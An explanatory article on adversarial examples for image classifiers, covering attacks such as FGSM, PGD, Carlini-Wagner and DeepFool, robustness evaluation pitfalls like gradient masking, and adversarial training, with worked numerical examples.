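# Adversarial training and reverse cross-entropy training for image classifiers

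## Image classifiers, cross-entropy and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "airplane". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on many labelled pictures sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. These networks do very well on ordinary photographs, but someone who deliberately alters a photograph slightly can usually make an ordinary network return a wrong label, even when a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial training prepares a network for such pictures by fitting it to worst-case alterations, while reverse cross-entropy training replaces the usual training loss with one that makes altered pictures easier to detect and reject.

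### From pixels to a label

Take a colour photograph of a truck, 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, so the network receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The output of the last hidden layer is a much shorter list of numbers, the final hidden vector, which serves as a compressed description of the image. One more round of multiplying and adding turns this vector into the logits, one score per class. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_L$ into probabilities that sum to one:

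$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Suppose there are only three classes, truck, car and ship, and the network gives the photograph logits of 2, 1 and −1 for them. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. The probabilities are therefore about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the network returns "truck".

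Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is, and the standard choice is cross-entropy (CE), minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

For the truck photograph, the loss is −log 0.705, or 0.35. If the true label were "ship", the loss would be 3.35. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise it fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The formula uses only the probability of the true class, so the loss would be the same whether the remaining 0.295 fell almost entirely on "car" or was split evenly between "car" and "ship". The reverse loss of Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, does depend on how that remainder is divided.

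Most experiments on these methods use three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32. ImageNet is the hardest of the three, with larger photographs and much finer classes (German shepherds and Dobermanns count as different answers). Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported clean accuracy of 99.4% for an ordinary network on MNIST and 95% for the best CIFAR-10 networks of the time. The ImageNet network that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reached 78.0%. Results on MNIST are a poor guide to results on the other two. Carlini and Wagner found that some defences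 forced an attacker to make somewhat larger changes to digits, but that attacks on CIFAR-10 could still produce images indistinguishable from the originals.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that some of the altered images were indistinguishable from the originals to the eye. The same altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or training data, a property researchers call transferability.

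Attacks on simpler classifiers are older. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen changes to the text that left the message readable. Lowd and Meek did the same soon afterwards.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns the particular wrong label the attacker chose, such as "ship" for an image of a truck. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defender who wants to make a strong claim of robustness should test against untargeted ones.

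### Norms and the perturbation budget

"Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one is a norm, a measure of the size of the change $\delta$ between the original image and the altered one. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

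The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest norm that the attacker may use.

Digital images commonly store each brightness value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, the attacker can change all 3,072 values of the truck photograph at once, moving each one up or down independently by as much as eight steps. A red value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108. Eight steps are about 3% of the full range, and papers often write the budget as 0.031.

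An L2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes to all values. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3/255, or change a single value by half its range. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well over that budget, so figures for the two norms can't be compared directly. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, fixes the budgets at 8/255 (L-infinity) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (L-infinity) for ImageNet.

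Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes to an image within a norm bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) concedes that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited, but argues that it makes claims precise enough to refute and that a classifier that fails under small changes within the bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

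### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a 3% change to the pixels can matter because its small effects add up. Suppose the gap between the "truck" logit and the "car" logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values, with weights that average 0.02 in absolute value. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction narrows the gap reduces it by 0.031 × 0.02 × 3,072, or about 1.9. The gap in the example above was 1, so the label flips to "car". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the gap by about 0.03. The total effect of a well-aimed change grows with the number of pixels while its L-infinity norm stays the same, which is why large inputs are so vulnerable.

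A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but over short distances it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. The calculation that gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step along the signs of that gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

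With $\epsilon$ = 0.007, this changed one network's label for an ImageNet photograph from panda to gibbon. On MNIST, with $\epsilon$ = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 would be very large for a photograph, but MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without trouble.

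One big step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with an L-infinity budget, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
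2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back inside the budget: set any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the label is still right, try again from another random point.

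FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and increase the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool search for the smallest change that alters the label.

### What the attacker knows

Both algorithms need the gradient, and hence the network's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and full knowledge of any defence. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can at most send in images and see the network's outputs. Because of transferability, a black-box attacker can often still succeed by training a substitute network on similar data, building adversarial examples against it, and trying them on the target.

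Some defences include a detector, a component that flags suspicious images. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, because the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. An adaptive attack targets the whole defence, and its designer works out why existing attacks might fail against it and changes them accordingly. White-box access alone doesn't make an attack adaptive, since running PGD with its default settings against a new defence uses the weights but may be optimising the wrong quantity.

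Terminology varies between papers. Carlini and Wagner call the oblivious attacker "zero-knowledge", whereas Biggio and Roli use that term for the black-box setting. Pang and colleagues use the term "oblivious". Their black-box attacker knows the kind of detector in place but not its parameters.

Carlini and colleagues call stopping an oblivious attacker an absolute bare minimum for a defense and see no justification for studying that attacker alone. They apply a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public except a small, replaceable key. Carlini and Wagner included oblivious attacks in their 2017 tests only to show that some detectors failed even there, and later regretted not saying so plainly. This criticism matters for reverse cross-entropy training because part of the evidence for it comes from oblivious attacks.

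### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the attacker's budget. There are too many such changes to try them all. With a budget of 8/255 and whole-number brightness values, each of an image's 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, so the number of possible altered images runs to about 3,780 digits. A general shortcut is also unlikely, since Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

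In practice, researchers measure robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and PGD then finds adversarial examples for 400 of them. The measured robust accuracy is 50%, but PGD may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining 500 images. The true robust accuracy is therefore 50% or lower, and any attack gives only an upper bound. AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test, tightens the bound by running each attack on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Its bound can still be far too high. For one published model it gave 18.50%, but the figure dropped to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues reran one of the four attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one.

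The bound is loosest when a defence makes the gradients uninformative. Multiplying all the truck network's logits by 1,000 turns them into 2,000, 1,000 and −1,000, and the computer rounds the softmax probability of "truck" to exactly 1. The loss is then 0, and so is its gradient at every pixel. FGSM adds nothing to the image and PGD stays at its random starting point, so the network looks almost perfectly robust. But the multiplication doesn't change the predicted label of any image, so every adversarial example for the original network also works on the new one. This is called gradient masking, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a saturated softmax as an example of it.

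An attacker can defeat the trick by dividing the logits by 1,000, or by using a loss on the logits rather than the probabilities. An attacker without access to the weights can instead create adversarial examples on a substitute network and transfer them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that such transferred examples overcome defences that rely on masking.

Real cases are less blatant than this one, and often unintentional. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, within the budgets set in the original papers. The paper also lists signs that gradients are misleading, such as single-step attacks beating iterated ones or black-box attacks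 beating white-box ones. Random sampling within the budget shouldn't find adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed, and an attack that works properly should reduce robust accuracy to zero when the budget is unlimited.

### Classify or reject

In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) sort defences by how they handle an altered image. One strategy is to classify the image correctly despite the alteration, so that a truck is still labelled a truck after any change within the attacker's budget. Adversarial training uses this strategy by generating attacks during training and fitting the network to them.

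The other strategy is to detect the altered image and reject it. Carlini and Wagner describe researchers turning to detection around 2017, after most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed. Pang and colleagues chose detection for the same reason, and developed reverse cross-entropy training to make it easier. Their network returns its label only if a score computed from the image is above a threshold, and otherwise returns "not sure". That can be good enough when a person is available. For example, a partly self-driving car could switch off its autopilot and ask the driver to take over. However, some ordinary images will also fall below the threshold. An attacker who knows about the detector has to produce a single image that gets both the wrong label and an unsuspicious score.

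## How the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks search for small changes

One way to measure a classifier's robustness at a given image is to find the nearest image that gets a different label. Large networks are too nonlinear for anyone to calculate that distance exactly, so researchers estimate it with attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs thousands of steps of gradient descent. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, solves that easier problem exactly, and usually needs only a few steps. Both end with an image that the network misclassifies, but the nearest such image may be much closer than the one they found.

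### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from an image $x$ and a target class $t$. They want the smallest change that gives the label $t$ and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't work with the condition "the label is $t$", which is either true or false and has no slope to follow. They therefore replace the condition with a loss $f$ that reaches zero when the target class draws level with its strongest rival, and minimise a weighted sum of that loss and the squared L2 length of the change:

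$$\min_{w}\; \Big\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $z_i(x')$ is the logit of class $i$ for the altered image $x'$, $c$ is the weight on the loss, and $\kappa$ sets how confident the misclassification has to be. The basic attack uses $\kappa = 0$.

The altered image is ½(tanh($w$) + 1). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For example, $w$ = 0.69 gives a brightness of 0.8, and $w$ = 2 gives 0.98. PGD keeps images valid by clipping them after each step, which can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. In practice the choice mattered little. With the loss above, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 distance on MNIST of 3.47 using tanh and 3.41 using clipping after each step.

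The loss subtracts the target's logit from the highest of the other logits. For the truck photograph with logits of 2, 1 and −1 for truck, car and ship, the loss for the target "car" is 2 − 1 = 1. It falls to zero when the logit for "car" equals the highest of the others, and with $\kappa = 0$ it goes no lower. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the algorithm then minimises only the distance. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so an attack that used it would keep increasing the distance to gain more confidence.

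The choice of $c$ is easiest to understand in a linear network with two inputs. Suppose an image has true class A, and class B's logit is 2 lower than A's. The gradient of B's logit minus A's is (3, 4), which has length 5, so a change of length $r$ in that direction narrows the gap by $5r$. While B's logit is lower, the attack with target B minimises $r^2 + c(2 - 5r)$. With $c$ = 0.1, the minimum is at $r$ = 0.25, where B's logit is still 0.75 lower, so the attack fails. With any $c$ of 0.16 or more, the minimum is at $r$ = 0.4, exactly on the boundary between the classes.

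The attack chooses $c$ by binary search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. Starting between 0 and 1, it would succeed at 0.5 and 0.25, fail at 0.125, succeed at 0.1875, and converge on about 0.16. On a real network, an unnecessarily large $c$ makes the attack less effective, because the first steps reduce the loss as fast as possible regardless of the distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but became less effective. The smallest $c$ that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

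The attack takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They also recommend several random starting points near the original image, since a single descent can get stuck. They then round the pixel values to whole numbers that an image file can store. If rounding makes the attack fail, a further search adjusts one pixel value at a time.

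The same paper also describes versions of the attack for other norms. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all changes are below it. Minimising the L-infinity norm directly works badly, because its gradient acts only on the largest change and the search swings back and forth between pixels.

### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on MNIST, including two versions of the same margin, one computed from logits and the other from softmax probabilities. The logit version reached a randomly chosen target class for every image. The probability version succeeded on 44% of images, and on only 18% when the target was the hardest class to reach.

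Because softmax saturates, the target's probability stays close to zero for most of the way from an image to its adversarial example and then rises sharply, while the target's logit rises almost linearly. For a loss based on the target's probability, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial example. A weight $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large near the boundary. A loss based on logits can use one value of $c$ for the whole search.

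This is also why multiplying the truck network's logits by 1,000 doesn't stop the attack. The gradient of the logit gap becomes 1,000 times larger, but the attack finds the same adversarial examples with a $c$ one thousandth the size. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask users of their published code, *nn robust attacks*, to supply a network without its softmax.

Defensive distillation, a defence that looked very strong in 2016, had much the same effect as that multiplication. It divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training and removed the division afterwards. The temperature was typically 100. The logits grew during training to offset the division, and their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482 in Carlini and Wagner's replication. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new L2 attack succeeded on every image. The average distance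 to the easiest wrong class rose only from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

DeepFool was among the attacks that failed because the gradients of the softmax outputs they used had vanished. Dividing the logits by 100 again would restore the gradients, but FGSM still failed after this change, and the paper doesn't explain why. So rescaling the logits won't necessarily make an older attack work.

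### High-confidence adversarial examples

With $\kappa = 0$, the search ends at the boundary, where the target class is barely ahead. With a larger $\kappa$, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. In the two-input example, setting $\kappa = 3$ increases the required change from 0.4 to 1. A logit lead of 20 makes the target class about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up.

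An attacker may accept the larger change because images made with a higher $\kappa$ are more likely to fool other networks too. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The success rate rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that rate took a $\kappa$ of 40. They recommend routinely testing any defence with transferred images, including one that masks its gradients.

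The value of $\kappa$ also matters when testing detectors. An adversarial example at the boundary has two nearly equal top logits, which are easy to detect. A tester who leaves $\kappa$ at 0 may therefore be testing a detector that checks for this on the easiest examples.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier and two classes. The gap between the classes is then $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and the label changes where $g$ is zero. Moving a distance $r$ straight along $w$ changes $g$ by $r\|w\|_2$, and moving at right angles to $w$ doesn't change it at all. The shortest route to the boundary therefore runs along $w$, and its length and direction follow directly:

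$$\text{distance} = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \text{step} = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

With more classes there is one such boundary for each wrong class. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so the algorithm approximates them with straight ones and repeats:

1. For every class other than the original label, compute how far its logit trails and the gradient of the difference between the two logits.
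2. Divide the first by the length of the second to estimate the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Take the step that would just reach the nearest boundary if the network were linear.
4. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.

The two-input example can be extended with a class C, which trails A by only 1 logit and has a gradient difference of (0.6, 0.8). This difference has length 1, so the boundary with C is 1/1 = 1 away, while the boundary with B is 2/5 = 0.4 away. DeepFool therefore steps towards B, although C has the higher logit. The step is 2/25 × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), which raises B's logit relative to A's by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, just enough for a tie.

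DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end because a tie isn't a misclassification, and on a curved boundary the steps can also settle on the boundary without crossing it. In the example, this overshoot increases the length from 0.4 to 0.408, and B scores higher. For the L-infinity norm, the distance formula divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's length, and the step moves every pixel by the same amount. Both inputs in the example would move by 2/7, or about 0.29.

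DeepFool was attractive because it was fast. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that it typically needed fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50. DeepFool's changes were also slightly smaller, at 2.3% of the image's L2 length compared with 2.4%. FGSM took 0.18 seconds but needed changes of 12%.

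### Why DeepFool can overestimate the distance

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, without checking whether a smaller change would have worked. "DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges that the procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

Curvature can make DeepFool greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose there are only two classes, and changing two inputs by $a$ and $b$ makes the true class's score exceed the other's by $1 - a - 4b^2$. At the original image, the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, so the linear approximation doesn't depend on $b$. DeepFool therefore changes only $a$, reaches the boundary at $a = 1$ and reports a distance of 1.02 after the overshoot. But the change $a = 0.125$, $b = 0.468$ also reaches the boundary, and its length is only 0.48. A Carlini-Wagner search that starts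 with a small nonzero $b$ can find this change, because it keeps shortening the change after reaching the boundary and can move along the boundary to the nearer point.

Carlini and Wagner compared the two attacks on ordinary networks, using the easiest wrong class for their own. Both succeeded on every image, with these average L2 distances:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
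| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

In the CIFAR-10 row, the two averages lie on opposite sides of 0.5, the usual L2 budget for that dataset. A tester who relied on DeepFool could easily credit an undefended network with robustness it doesn't have. The gap might be a different size with another version of DeepFool, since Carlini and Wagner wrote their own for the comparison and implementations of the same attack can differ a lot. The Carlini-Wagner attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 methods.

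### Smallest change or fixed budget

A run of PGD shows whether it can find an adversarial example within one chosen budget. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool, gives a distance for each image, and these distances translate into a robust accuracy at any budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write this as

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \epsilon\big]$$

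where $d(x)$ is the distance that the attack found for image $x$ and $N$ is the number of images. The formula counts the images whose distance exceeds the budget. Suppose that five images have L2 distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.7, where 0 means that the network already gets the unaltered image wrong. Clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is at most 60% with a budget of 0.25 and at most 20% with a budget of 0.5.

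Conversely, a tester can run a fixed-budget attack with different budgets to search for the smallest one at which it succeeds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of search to compare both families of attack on the same scale.

Both translations hold only within a single norm. Average distances can also be misleading when an attack fails on some images. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses, the probability margin succeeded on only 44% of images for random targets. Its average distance over those images was 3.22, which looks better than the logit margin's 3.47 only because the failures are left out.

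The full curve of robust accuracy against budget also gives information that accuracy at a single budget does not. When Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack's ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the defences moved by at least five places.

### AutoAttack and newer attacks

AutoAttack is a fixed-budget test with four components. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which resembles the Carlini-Wagner margin but divides one gap between logits by another. Multiplying every logit by 1,000, as in the trick with the truck network, leaves that ratio unchanged. The third component, Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square, uses trial and error instead of gradients, so it can succeed where masked gradients stop the other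 three.

The choice of loss seems to matter even for the same algorithm. AttackBench tested two implementations of APGD on ImageNet with an L2 norm. The better one, which used DLR by default, scored 95.9%, and the other, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2%. The test didn't isolate the loss from other differences in the code.

Those scores measure how close an attack comes to the best known result for each image, which is the smallest change that any of Cinà and colleagues' 102 attack implementations found. An attack that matched this on every image would score 100%. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They averaged the scores over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them with some defence.

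DeepFool did badly on CIFAR-10, where two implementations of it were among the five attacks with the lowest L2 scores. The better one scored 40.6%, barely above the 37.9% for a single gradient step with a well-chosen budget. The best L2 attacks, DDN and APGD, both reached 92.9%. In the L-infinity norm, DeepFool scored 46.8%, below FGSM's 62.9%. More computing time wouldn't have helped much, since DeepFool stops once the label changes and used only about a quarter of its allowance in the L2 test.

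The Carlini-Wagner result is harder to interpret because the benchmark limited the binary search and all the gradient steps to 2,000 passes in total, while 20 rounds of 10,000 steps would take about 400,000. Some implementations also wasted half of their backward passes by calculating the gradients of the two logits separately. The L-infinity version scored 62.5% on CIFAR-10 and failed outright on about 14% of images, and the L2 version ranked in neither the top five nor the bottom five. These scores show that the attack is inefficient, but they are little evidence of how small a change it can find with more passes.

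*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes Carlini-Wagner as the state of the art for finding small L2 changes, but criticises the number of iterations it needs. The paper introduces DDN, an attack that aims to find similarly small changes with much less computation. Nearly all the top attacks in AttackBench normalise the gradient so that its raw size doesn't determine the step size, and the winners all vary the step size during the run. Several newer minimum-norm attacks also replace the search over $c$ with a radius that they shrink after a success and expand after a failure.

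Poor code can make a good algorithm give bad results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that APGD's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 26% with the version in a popular software library. By default, that version restarted the attack five times at each budget, which used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

The strongest recent tests combine attacks. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, which did not include Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool. On 13 defended networks not used to choose the ensembles, the largest L2 ensemble always matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget. It lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% for one ImageNet network. In the L-infinity norm, AutoAttack was slightly better, by 0.2 points on average. Because all seven attacks rely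 on gradients, the ensembles can't reliably test a defence that masks gradients.

An adversarial example within the budget counts against a defence whichever attack found it, and DeepFool can look for one with little computation. A DeepFool run that fails or reports a large distance is very weak evidence of robustness, especially if the code used softmax outputs. A long Carlini-Wagner run in the L2 norm, on logits and with several starting points, is a much stronger test. When a paper reports that a defence withstood such a run, the details to check are the number of steps, the search over $c$, the value of $\kappa$, and whether anyone adapted the loss to the defence.

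## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. Before each weight update, the attack alters the images in the current batch to raise the loss as far as the perturbation budget allows. The update then fits the network to the altered images with their original labels. Because each update changes the network, the attack has to run again every time, and it accounts for most of the computation.

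### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the largest loss that any permitted change can cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled images. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

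The objective defines in advance which attacks the network should withstand. If the largest loss for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the true class a probability above one half after every permitted change, so no permitted attack can make the network misclassify the image. A low loss under PGD doesn't prove this, since PGD may not find the largest loss.

### One training step

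For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Take a two-class classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an image with just three input values, (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The margin is the weighted sum, 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the label is right as long as the margin is positive. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the worst change lowers the inputs that have positive weights and raises the one that has a negative weight. That gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), and the margin falls to 0.85. In general, the fall is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values:

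$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot (x+\delta) = w \cdot x - \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

In this example, the margin falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. Two-class cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−margin), so the loss rises from 0.26 to 0.36.

Training then updates the weights using the gradient at the altered inputs. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are about (2.15, −0.91, 0.59). The margin on the original image rises to 1.34 and the worst-case margin rises from 0.85 to 0.98. In the formula for the worst-case margin, each weight adds its share of the weighted sum and subtracts $\epsilon$ times its size. If an input is usually smaller than $\epsilon$, its weight usually subtracts more than it adds, so training shrinks that weight.

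With a deep network, PGD takes the place of the exact solution:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights, using its true label.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights and go on to the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255 each. For MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. They started PGD from only one random point per image, because they would use a new one on the next pass through the training set.

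### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, even though a network with different weights would have different worst-case images. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is correct. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists and is continuous, and that a single change $\delta^*$ gives the highest loss. Then the gradient of the worst-case loss is simply the ordinary gradient at $\delta^*$:

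$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

This is plausible because the worst change to a linear classifier's input depends only on the signs of the weights, so a small update to the weights leaves that change the same.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Functions that replace negative values with zero have a kink at zero, and PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of changes, so the update at least reduces the loss on the adversarial example PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply and relies on the method's good results in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers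 for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be zero at a point short of the maximum, in which case training can't proceed.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more basic problem. Even if the attack finds a true maximum, the update can increase the worst-case loss when several changes to the image tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and changes A and B tie for the highest loss on an image. The gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 2) under A and (1, −1) under B. If PGD finds A, training might move the weights by −0.1 × (1, 2). That lowers the loss under A by 0.5 but raises the loss under B by 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. A smaller learning rate would reduce this increase but not eliminate it.

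Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any maximum gives a direction of descent. They showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and concluded that moving the opposite way lowers it, but in the example both directions raise it.

Latorre and colleagues propose an alternative that uses several adversarial examples for each image. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it combines the examples' gradients into a weighted average chosen to reduce the worst-case loss. In the example, one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, this method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with the usual components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory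 can't explain why.

### Do PGD restarts reach the same loss?

The main evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough comes from experiments with restarts. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

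The PGD runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the changes they made to the image were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does, so a network trained against PGD should resist all such attacks. Their experiments can't rule out rare, isolated maxima that PGD misses. Restarts still matter when testing a network, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to flip a label. On their MNIST network, going from one 40-step run to 20 runs lowered measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

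### Why robust training needs a larger network

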